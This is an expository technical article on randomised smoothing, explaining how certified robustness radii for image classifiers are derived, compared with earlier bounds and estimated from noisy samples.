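# Certified adversarial robustness through randomised smoothing, for classifiers and for regression

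## Adversarial perturbations and the idea of voting under noise

Randomised smoothing is a method for making a machine-learning model provably stable against small, deliberate changes to its input. It does not change the model itself. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and summarises the answers. For a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, the summary is a majority vote. Researchers working on image classifiers developed the method in 2018 and 2019, when attackers had already broken most existing defences.

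### The attack and its size

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that such changes are easy to find in deep networks. They took a correctly classified image and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixel values that would make the network output that label. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they used an approximate numerical search, which succeeded on every image they tried in every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet labels ordinary photographs "ostrich" after changes too faint to see. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately on different data, so the problem is not specific to one training run.

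Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that networks make these mistakes with high confidence. Later surveys, including Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, reuse their picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. Researchers still study the problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines it in one of the standard architectures for image recognition.

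To prove anything about attacks one first has to fix what the attacker may do, and a statement of that is a threat model. Work on certified defences mostly grants the attacker full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and limits only the size of the perturbation, as Li, Xie and Li explain in *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field. The measure of size here is the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length. If δ is the list of changes to the d pixel values of an image, then

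‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²),

and the attacker may add any δ whose norm is below a chosen bound. Geometrically, the attacker can move the image anywhere inside a ball around the original.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels (the full range), ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. A perturbation of the same norm spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image changes each value by less than one level.

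The ball excludes many perturbations. Anderson and colleagues also show a stop sign with stickers on it, which a person reads easily but a network may misread. Changing a patch of 100 values by half their range gives a norm of 5, well beyond the usual certified radii for large images. Rotating a picture slightly can give an even larger norm, since it alters nearly every pixel.

### Defences that pass tests and defences with proofs

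The evidence for an empirical defence is that known attacks fail against it, but tests cover only the attacks somebody thought to run. The most successful empirical defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training set.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences accepted at a single machine-learning conference. Most attacks follow the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest. Seven of the nine defences only made that gradient useless to an attacker, by breaking or randomising it, and did not remove the adversarial examples. With attacks adapted to each case, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training held up better,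 keeping 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. But that figure reflects only the attacks available at the time, and proving a defence robust requires showing that no attack works.

A certified defence comes with a certificate, which is a proof that the output stays within stated limits for every perturbation up to a stated size. For a classifier, the certificate guarantees that the predicted class is the same everywhere within some distance r of the input, called the certified radius. This guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within that radius.

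The direct way to get a certificate is to verify the network. Li and colleagues formulate this as minimising, over the ball, the margin between the network's score for the correct class and its score for a rival class. If the minimum is positive for every rival, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. Exact verification solves this minimisation, so it ends with either a certificate or an adversarial example. Conservative verification computes a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound gives a sound certificate, but a negative one is inconclusive because the network may still be robust at that input.

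Both approaches struggled with large networks. The usual unit in these networks is the ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Exact verification has to consider both cases for every unit whose input could be either positive or negative within the ball, and each such unit doubles the number of cases. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm has a running time that stays manageable as networks grow. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), the 2017 verifier Reluplex could take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden units.

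Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified much larger networks, with over 100,000 ReLUs, largely by proving in advance that most units could not switch within the ball. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they found adversarial examples within the allowed range (a change of at most 0.1 to each pixel) for 4.38% of test images and certified the rest. But *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that this kind of solver is fast on networks trained with verification in mind and much slower on normally trained ones. Cohen and colleagues wrote more bluntly that networks of that size were verifiable only if their training had impaired what they could express.

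Conservative methods scale better but give looser bounds. A typical one takes the range of values each pixel can have, computes a range for every unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer. Each step allows combinations of values that no real input could produce, and the slack accumulates until the final bound is too wide to certify anything. Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this too reduces accuracy. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the conservative methods that analyse the network directly scale only as far as Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet benchmark. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius.

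### The vote

Smoothing gets round this by certifying a different model. The original classifier f becomes the base classifier, a black box to query. The noise η is Gaussian, with an independent draw for every pixel value and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give on a noisy copy of the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

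The 2013 experiments already suggested that voting under noise might help. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 that reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left 51% of them correctly classified. They pictured adversarial examples as small pockets in the space of images that random sampling around an image rarely hits. If so, these pockets would have little effect on a vote over random samples.

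Suppose σ is 0.5 and f classifies 1,000 noisy copies of a panda photograph, with 870 votes for "panda", 90 for "gibbon" and 40 spread over other classes. We treat these shares as the true probabilities here, although a real certificate must allow for sampling error. If an attacker adds a perturbation of norm 0.1, the centre of the Gaussian distribution of noisy copies moves by 0.1. The old and new distributions overlap so much that the probability of any outcome can change by at most about 8 percentage points, whatever f is. The probability of "panda" is therefore still at least 79% and that of "gibbon" at most 17%, so "panda" still wins. A sharper argument gives a larger certified radius, which grows with σ and with pA, the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy.

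The noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise at σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, and Cohen and colleagues describe it as drowning out the perturbation. The noise can also obscure the panda, so f has to be able to classify heavily corrupted images.

The proof does not depend on the internals of f, so it holds for a network of any size or design. Smoothing could therefore be applied to the full ImageNet benchmark, with over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, when network verification had not reached that scale. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, still called it the strongest certification method available. But the method is conservative, so an input that gets no certificate may still be robust.

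### Certified accuracy, and what a certificate leaves open

The usual score for a certified defence is certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies to radius r or more. At r = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. At larger r it is a lower bound on the model's accuracy on those test inputs under any attack of norm below r. One of the ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained has a certified accuracy of about 49% at r = 0.5, against 67% without an attack. The 18-point difference comes from images that it classifies correctly but cannot certify to radius 0.5, and an attack within that radius may or may not make it misclassify them.

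A certificate for a single input is computed without the true label, so it cannot show that the prediction is correct, only that it will not change within the certified radius. A classifier that labels every image "panda" has an infinite certified radius at every input but is correct on about one ImageNet picture in a thousand. A large radius around a wrong prediction means that the prediction stays wrong even under large perturbations. Certified accuracy at a given radius therefore counts only inputs that are classified correctly and certified to at least that radius.

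The certificate also applies only to g, so a developer who certifies g but deploys f to save computation has no guarantee. Smoothing doesn't make f any harder to attack, and f can disagree with g on the clean image. The guarantee requires using the vote, which means running f many times for each input (usually about 100,000 times for a certificate, according to Voráček).

### From heuristic noise to PixelDP

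People used noise as a defence before anyone could prove that it worked. Cohen and colleagues credit Cao and Gong (2017) and Liu and colleagues (2018) with techniques close to smoothing, but these came without guarantees. Other randomised defences added too little noise, and attackers broke them. Designers had no theory for working out how much noise to add, where to add it, or how much protection it would give.

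Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues supplied the first such theory in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), and called their defence PixelDP. Differential privacy is a technique for publishing statistics from a database without exposing anyone in it. The publisher adds enough randomness that altering one record can only slightly change the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If a randomised network meets the privacy condition for changes up to a given norm, an attacker limited to that norm cannot change any class's average score by much, so a class that leads by a wide enough margin still has the highest score.

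Privacy guarantees also still hold after any further computation on the randomised data, so if noise is added early in a network, the later layers need no analysis. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise inside a small separate network, trained to reproduce its input, and placed it in front of Google's existing Inception-v3 classifier. The combination reached a certified accuracy of 59% against perturbations of norm below 0.09, while ordinary accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%. The radius is tiny, but to their knowledge nobody had certified robustness on a dataset and network of that size before.

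PixelDP averaged class scores and usually added noise inside the network, whereas Cohen and colleagues added noise to the input and counted votes. They renamed the method because their analysis no longer used differential privacy, and they replaced the earlier, looser bounds with the largest radius provable from the vote probabilities alone.

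## Why the winning class cannot change within a computable radius

The radius that Cohen and colleagues derived depends on the noise level σ, the winning class's probability pA and the probability pB that the base classifier f returns the runner-up on a noisy copy of the input x. Their theorem is that the smoothed classifier g returns the same class at x + δ as at x for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < r, where

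r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. The inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. It is negative for probabilities below one half, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p).

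With only two classes the runner-up gets every vote that the winner does not, so pB = 1 − pA and the formula reduces to

r = σ Φ⁻¹(pA).

This shorter form also works with a thousand classes, provided pA is above one half, because no rival can then have more than 1 − pA of the votes. It gives a smaller radius than the full formula when the losing votes are spread over several classes. For the panda photograph with σ = 0.5, where "panda" had 87% of the votes and "gibbon" 9%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.62 and the short one 0.56. Cohen and colleagues observed that the losing votes typically go to a single runner-up, so the two forms then nearly agree.

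The theorem holds even if f gives random answers. It also holds if we replace pA with a lower bound and pB with an upper bound. People use these bounds in practice because they can only estimate a neural network's probabilities from samples.

### The classifier that loses the most votes

In the two-class case, suppose an attacker shifts the input x by a fixed perturbation δ. Noisy copies of the original input follow a Gaussian distribution centred at x, and noisy copies of the attacked input follow the same distribution centred at x + δ. The defender knows that f classifies a share pA of the original input's noisy copies as "panda". The goal is to show, without running f on the attacked input's noisy copies, that it would classify more than half of them as "panda" too.

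Since f is a black box, the proof has to cover every classifier that could have produced the share pA at x. It only needs to check the worst one, which gives the fewest "panda" votes at x + δ. If "panda" keeps a majority under that classifier, it also keeps one under f.

A two-class classifier is just a division of the input space into a "panda" region and the rest. So the problem is to find, among all regions that hold probability pA under the first Gaussian, the one that holds the least under the second. Neyman and Pearson solved this in 1933 while working on statistical tests. Their setting was a sample that comes from one of two known distributions, and they wanted the rule that most often detects the second distribution for a given rate of false alarms. The solution is to rank points by the ratio of the two densities. Here one fills the "panda" region with the points z where the ratio

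(density of z under the Gaussian at x + δ) / (density of z under the Gaussian at x)

is lowest, and stops when the region holds probability pA under the Gaussian at x.

Let S be the region where the ratio of the second Gaussian's density to the first's is at most t, with t chosen so that S has probability pA under the first Gaussian. No other region with probability pA under the first Gaussian has a lower probability than S under the second. To see why, let R be any such region. The part of S that R leaves out and the part of R outside S have the same probability m under the first Gaussian. Under the second, the part left out has probability at most t·m, because the ratio never exceeds t inside S, and the part outside S has probability at least t·m, because the ratio exceeds t there. So R has at least as high a probability as S under the second Gaussian.

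For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio has a simple form:

exp( (2 δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖₂²) / (2σ²) ).

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the perturbation δ. All other directions cancel, however many pixels the image has. The ratio is low when z has not moved far in the direction of δ, so S is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The worst classifier returns "panda" up to that boundary and something else beyond it.

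The rest is one-dimensional. Measured along δ, noisy copies of x have mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the boundary has to lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x for the "panda" side to hold probability pA. Noisy copies of x + δ have the same spread, but their mean has moved towards the boundary by ‖δ‖₂. The worst classifier therefore answers "panda" on them with probability

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

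This is above one half exactly when the expression inside Φ is positive, which means ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). For the worst-case classifier, the predicted class changes when the centre of the noise crosses the decision boundary. The condition depends only on the length of δ, so the certified set is a ball.

With more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues run the argument twice, once for the winner and once for a rival class. The worst case for the winner is a half-space on the near side. The worst case for the rival is a half-space on the far side, which has probability pB at x and whose probability grows as the noise moves towards it. At x + δ the rival's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Setting the winner's lower limit equal to this upper limit gives the full formula, which can certify a winner without a majority. With pA = 0.4 and pB = 0.2, the radius is 0.29σ, whereas the short form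 certifies nothing.

The radius depends on pA as follows when σ = 0.5. The last column gives the smallest share of votes the winning class could have after a perturbation of norm 0.5.

| pA | Φ⁻¹(pA) | Certified radius r | Smallest possible share at norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.253 | 0.127 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 1.282 | 0.641 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 2.326 | 1.163 | 0.91 |

Raising pA from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0.6 to 0.9, so each noisy copy that f gets wrong reduces the radius more when pA is close to 1. As pA approaches 1, the radius grows without limit. This is reasonable because a Gaussian gives some probability to every part of the input space, so pA can equal 1 only if f returns the same class almost everywhere. At a fixed pA, the radius is proportional to σ, although more noise usually lowers pA.

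The overlap argument for the panda photograph gave looser bounds because it allowed every region's probability to change by the largest amount possible for any region, about 8 percentage points for a perturbation of norm 0.1. A region that holds 87% of the probability cannot lose that much. For the same perturbation, the half-space calculation gives "panda" a probability of at least 82% (instead of 79%) and "gibbon" at most 13% (instead of 17%). It also raises the certified radius from 0.51 to 0.62.

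### Smaller radii from privacy and from information theory

Lecuyer and colleagues had compared the same two Gaussians through differential privacy. Write X for a noisy copy of x and Y for a noisy copy of x + δ. The privacy literature supplies an inequality for Gaussian noise, which holds for every class c:

Pr( f(X) = c ) ≤ e^β · Pr( f(Y) = c ) + γ, with γ = 1.25 · exp( −σ²β² / (2‖δ‖₂²) ).

The inequality holds for any β between 0 and 1, and also with X and Y exchanged. Applying the original version to the winning class and the exchanged version to a rival shows that the winner keeps its lead whenever pA > e^(2β)·pB + γ(1 + e^β). Solving this condition for ‖δ‖₂ gives a radius for each β, and the user can choose the β that makes it largest.

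Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy inequality with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how different two distributions are, indexed by an order λ > 0. For the two Gaussians here, the divergence is λ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²). Running f on the noisy copies cannot increase it, so the divergence between the two vote distributions is at most this amount. They also derived, from pA and pB, the smallest divergence at which the winner can change. Any perturbation that keeps the divergence below that threshold is safe, and one again picks the best λ.

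Cohen and colleagues rewrote both results in their own notation, which makes them easy to compare. At pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1 the radii are about:

| Argument | Certified radius | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy (Lecuyer and colleagues) | 0.39σ | 0.20 |
| Rényi divergence (Li, Chen and colleagues) | 1.03σ | 0.52 |
| Neyman–Pearson (Cohen and colleagues) | 1.28σ | 0.64 |

All three radii are for the same smoothed classifier and use the same votes, so they differ only because of the proofs. The privacy argument gives the smallest radius. It summarises the relation between the two Gaussians with a single pair of numbers (β, γ), and because it requires β ≤ 1, its radius never exceeds 0.57σ, even for a unanimous vote. The Rényi argument also keeps only one number for each λ, but its radius has no such limit and comes fairly close to the best one.

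Differential privacy can give tight certificates if one uses more than a single (ε, δ) pair. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, identify the hockey-stick divergences, which are closely tied to the definition of differential privacy, as the family that characterises tight certificates. They still describe the Neyman–Pearson lemma as the standard route, but it requires working out the density ratio by hand for each kind of noise. That took one line for Gaussian noise on an image. Rose and Oprea want to certify classifiers against attackers who also tamper with the training data, and their noise includes random subsampling of the training set. The resulting density is a mixture with an enormous number of components, so they use divergences, which they can bound piece by piece.

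### Where the radius is exact and where it is far too small

Cohen and colleagues also proved that r is the largest radius anyone can certify without more information about f. For any δ longer than r, there is a base classifier with exactly the probabilities pA and pB at x whose smoothed version returns a different class at x + δ. The half-space classifier from the proof is an example. So pA and pB alone are not enough to certify any set that contains the ℓ2 ball of radius r and extends beyond it, which makes that ball the natural shape for Gaussian noise.

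This kind of tightness means that for each perturbation outside the ball some classifier would fail, but a particular trained classifier need not fail just outside its certified radius.

The certified radius is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. Such a classifier f computes w·x + b and returns one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Its decision boundary is flat, which is the worst-case shape in the theorem. More than half of the Gaussian noise around x falls on x's side of the boundary, so the smoothed classifier g always agrees with f. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, and the certified radius equals this distance at every noise level σ. Suppose the distance is 0.6. At σ = 0.5, f keeps its answer on 88.5% of noisy copies of x, and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.885) = 0.6. At σ = 1, f keeps its answer on only 72.6%, and the radius is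 again 0.6.

At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier on the number line that returns −1 between −t and t and +1 everywhere else. Let σ = 1 and t = 0.613. At x = 0, about 54% of the noisy copies fall outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier g returns +1 and the certified radius is 0.1. Moving x in either direction increases this share, which reaches about 70% at x = 1. Therefore g returns +1 everywhere and its true robust radius is infinite. Choosing t so that the share at 0 approaches one half from above makes the certified radius arbitrarily small, while the true radius stays infinite.

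The certificate fails here because it has to allow for a half-space that would give the same 54% at x = 0. Ruling out that half-space would require measuring something besides the class probabilities at a single point.

### An attack outside the ball

A neural network's decision boundaries are neither flat nor arranged to make the certified radius much smaller than the true one, so the true radius has to be investigated by experiment. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each image that it classified correctly and that had a certified radius r, they searched for a perturbation that changed the prediction at distances up to 1.5r and up to 2r. The search took 20 gradient steps, each averaged over 1,000 noisy copies. It succeeded for some of the images at both distances. For an image where the attack succeeded within 1.5r, the certified radius is at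 least two thirds of the true radius.

The failures are much less informative, because either the certificate was conservative for those images or the attack missed a perturbation that exists. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not optimised the quantity an attacker cares about. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explained in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that this first attack maximised the average loss over noisy copies, where the loss is −log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. To change the smoothed prediction, an attacker should instead average the probabilities and then take the logarithm.

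The order matters because the logarithm makes the loss very large where the correct class has a tiny probability, so a few noisy copies can dominate the average. Suppose one perturbation leaves the network certain of the correct class on 90% of noisy copies and reduces that probability to 10⁻¹⁰ on the other 10%. The average loss is 2.3, but the correct class still has 90% of the votes. Suppose a second perturbation reduces the correct class to a probability of 0.4 on every copy, with 0.6 for a rival. The average loss is only 0.9, but the rival wins every vote. The first attack would choose the first perturbation because its average loss is higher, even though only the second changes the winning class. The corrected attack would choose the second.

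Salman and colleagues tried the corrected attack on the CIFAR-10 models of Cohen and colleagues. With a single noisy copy per step, it did worse than an ordinary attack on f. It became stronger with more copies, with no noticeable improvement beyond 128. The attack narrowed the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so part of the apparent slack in the certificates came from weak attacks. Nobody can tell from such an experiment how much of the remaining gap is slack in the proof.

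### A speed limit on Gaussian averages

Salman and colleagues also found a second proof of the theorem. It uses a more general result about functions with values between 0 and 1, so the result applies to more than votes.

Let h be any function that assigns to each input a number between 0 and 1, and let

ĥ(x) = E[ h(x + η) ], where η ~ N(0, σ²I),

be its average over the noise. Then for every input x and every perturbation δ,

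Φ( Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ) ≤ ĥ(x + δ) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) + ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

Equivalently, Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) changes by at most 1/σ for each unit of distance that x moves, which means it is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. The original function h, before averaging, need not be Lipschitz and may jump any number of times.

The result requires the values of h to stay between 0 and 1 and σ to be the same at every input. If ĥ(x) is 0 or 1 at some point x, Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) is infinite, but h must then equal that same value almost everywhere, so ĥ is constant.

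For example, if ĥ(x) = 0.7 and σ = 0.5, then after a perturbation of norm 0.2 the average lies between Φ(0.524 − 0.4) ≈ 0.55 and Φ(0.524 + 0.4) ≈ 0.82. The interval extends further below 0.7 than above it because a perturbation can change the average less when it is closer to 0 or 1.

To prove the result, Salman and colleagues set σ = 1 and compute how fast ĥ can change as x moves in a direction u of length 1. The rate of change is

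E[ h(x + Z) · (Z·u) ],

where Z is standard Gaussian noise and Z·u is its component in the direction u. Now fix the average ĥ(x) at some value p and look for the h that makes this rate as large as possible. Since h cannot exceed 1 and has to average p, the best choice is to set h = 1 where Z·u is largest and h = 0 elsewhere. This is a half-space again, and a swap argument like the earlier one shows that no other h does better. The rate for the half-space is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ(s) = exp(−s²/2)/√(2π) is the standard normal density.

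By the chain rule, the rate of change of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is the rate of change of ĥ divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so it is at most 1. Noise with standard deviation σ scales every distance by σ, so the limit becomes 1/σ.

By this calculation, an average of 0.5 can change at a rate of up to 0.40/σ, an average of 0.9 at up to 0.18/σ and an average of 0.99 at only 0.027/σ. Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 1 just enough to make the limit the same everywhere. Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, that ĥ changes at a rate of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. Used alone, this bound could never certify a radius above 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote.

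To derive the classification theorem, for each class let h be 1 where f returns that class and 0 elsewhere, so that ĥ is the class's share of the votes. Under a perturbation δ, Φ⁻¹ of the winner's share falls by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, and Φ⁻¹ of a rival's share rises by at most the same amount. The gap between them starts at Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) and shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖₂/σ, so the winning class cannot change while ‖δ‖₂ is less than (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

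Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) proved the same limit independently in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, using an argument closer to Cohen and colleagues'. They replaced h with a random function H that returns 1 with probability h(x) and 0 otherwise. H has the same Gaussian average as h, and the Neyman–Pearson argument already covers random yes-or-no functions, so comparing H with half-spaces gives both sides of the inequality.

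The limit also applies to outputs other than class votes. Levine and colleagues applied it to saliency maps, which score each pixel of an image by how much it influenced a network's answer. An attacker can scramble these maps without changing the answer. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and are averaged over noise, the limit applies to each pixel separately. With σ = 0.5 and an attack budget of 0.1, a pixel with an average score of 0.8 is certain to stay ahead of every pixel whose average was 0.67 or less. For a model that predicts a number, h can be the answer to a yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether it is below 10, and ĥ is then the probability of a yes under noise.

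The limit also holds at thresholds other than one half. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the winner, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the attacker may be able to reduce its share to just over one half. A finite sample of votes then cannot identify the winner reliably, and the procedure abstains. To prevent this, a user can require the share to stay above a higher value p₀, and the radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the share stays above 0.7 within a radius of 0.38, compared with 0.64 for a bare majority. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) applies stricter thresholds in a cascade of smoothed classifiers with different noise levels, where a classifier abstains if its winning share is p₀ or less.

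## Estimating the certificate from random samples

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, because it is the share of a Gaussian distribution in thousands of dimensions that falls inside an irregular region. Users instead estimate it from a finite number of votes. Cohen and colleagues gave two procedures for this. PREDICT finds the class that the smoothed classifier g returns, and CERTIFY also finds a radius. An unlucky draw of noise can make either procedure return a wrong answer, so the user chooses an acceptable failure probability α in advance, usually 0.001.

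### PREDICT

PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies of x and selects the two classes with the most votes. If these two were equally likely, the votes between them would split like tosses of a fair coin. PREDICT computes the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If that probability is at most α, it returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. The threshold comes from a result by the statisticians Hung and Fithian, who showed that when the wrong class leads, this test accepts it with probability at most α. PREDICT therefore returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α.

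Suppose 100 noisy copies give 60 votes for "panda", 30 for "gibbon" and 10 for other classes. Ninety tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 30 about 0.2% of the time. This is more than α, so PREDICT abstains even though "panda" has twice as many votes as "gibbon". With 1,000 copies and the same vote shares, it returns "panda".

For an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of test images at n = 100, on 4% at n = 1,000 and on 1% at n = 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because g misclassified most of the images on which PREDICT had abstained at n = 100. A prediction at n = 100 took 0.15 seconds.

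### CERTIFY

A radius requires a lower bound on pA as well as the identity of the winner. CERTIFY works in four steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100) and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Discard those votes, run f on n new noisy copies (usually 100,000), and count the k votes for the guessed class.
3. From k and n, compute a lower bound on the probability of the guessed class that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
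4. If the bound is above one half, return the guessed class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The guess and the bound need separate samples because the bound in step 3 is valid only for a class chosen before the count. Suppose f returns "panda" and "gibbon" equally often. A lucky run of "panda" votes can push the bound for "panda" above one half with probability up to α, and the same is true for "gibbon". Counting first and then certifying whichever class is ahead allows either error, so the failure probability doubles. If the bound is computed from fresh votes, the luck that produced the guess does not affect it.

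A wrong guess does little harm. If the guessed class really has at most half the votes, the bound exceeds one half with probability at most α, and otherwise CERTIFY abstains. The first sample can be small because in practice f assigns most noisy copies of an input to a single class.

For step 3, Cohen and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. Each vote either goes to the guessed class or does not, so the count follows a binomial distribution. The lower bound p̲ is the probability at which a count of k or more would be just rare enough to occur with probability α:

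P( Binomial(n, p̲) ≥ k ) = α.

The bound can exceed the true probability only if the count is so high that the probability of a count at least that high was below α, which happens with probability at most α. The bound holds for any n because it doesn't use a normal approximation. The same reasoning gives bounds on percentiles when applied to the ranks of sorted outputs, but variances and gradients need other inequalities.

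Take a classifier that agrees with itself on 99% of noisy copies. With n = 100 and k = 99 the equation is

p̲¹⁰⁰ + 100 · p̲⁹⁹ · (1 − p̲) = 0.001,

and its solution is p̲ ≈ 0.911. Larger samples with the same 99% agreement give:

| n | Votes for the guessed class | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius | Radius if all n votes agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 0.911 | 1.35σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 | 1.98σ | 2.46σ |
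| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ |

If we knew that pA was exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σ. A thousand samples give 85% of that and 100,000 give 98%, so for this input further sampling would barely increase the radius.

### The ceiling

The last column of the table behaves differently. When all n votes agree, the equation for the bound reduces to p̲ⁿ = α, so p̲ = α^(1/n), and the largest radius that CERTIFY can ever return is

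r_max = σ Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) ).

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the ceiling is about 3.81σ. This ceiling applies even to a classifier that gives every image the same label, whose true radius is infinite. The ceiling rises very slowly with n. A million samples raise it to 4.35σ, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million. The choice of α matters less, since making it a thousand times smaller at n = 100,000 lowers the ceiling only to 3.64σ.

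Because the sample size limits the radius that can be certified, almost every published plot shows certified accuracy falling gradually as the radius grows and then dropping straight to zero. For σ = 0.5 the limit is 1.91, and the ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained at that noise level has a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5 and 0% at radius 2. Many of the images that lose their certificate at the drop may be robust at much larger radii, but the sample is too small to prove it.

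### What α promises over a test set

For any given input, CERTIFY returns a false certificate with probability at most α. At α = 0.001, this allows up to ten false certificates on average over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their published figures approximate certified accuracy. They also derived a correction that gives a lower bound on the true certified accuracy. If 49% of 500 images are certified at the same α, the lower bound is about 48%, with 99.9% confidence. Because the difference is so small, they left the correction out of their plots. In these scores, an abstention counts as a wrong answer.

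### Seconds per image

The main practical drawback of smoothing is the time sampling takes. On one consumer graphics card in 2019, CERTIFY took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image, almost all of it spent running f. At these speeds, the whole CIFAR-10 test set takes about 42 hours. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images; the full validation set of 50,000 would have taken about two months.

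A system that has been certified offline can answer with PREDICT, which needs far fewer samples, but a small sample makes it easier for an attacker to force an abstention inside the certified radius. Suppose σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, so the certified radius is 0.64, and an attacker adds a perturbation of norm 0.63. In the worst case this reduces the winning class's share to 50.9%. The class still wins, so the certificate is correct. But with 100 votes PREDICT needs a split of at least 67 to 33 between two classes to answer, and at a true share of 50.9% this happens in about one run in a thousand. PREDICT would need about 36,000 votes to have even a 50% chance of answering, unless the user has certified the stricter threshold p₀ described earlier.

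### Stopping when the answer is clear

Drawing a fixed 100,000 samples is wasteful when the user only wants to know whether an input is robust at one chosen radius, which means testing whether pA is above a known threshold. Voráček calculates that if pA is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, 1,000 samples reduce the chance of a wrong decision to about two in a billion. However, the user cannot keep checking the bound as samples arrive and stop once it looks good, because each check adds another chance of a wrong decision.

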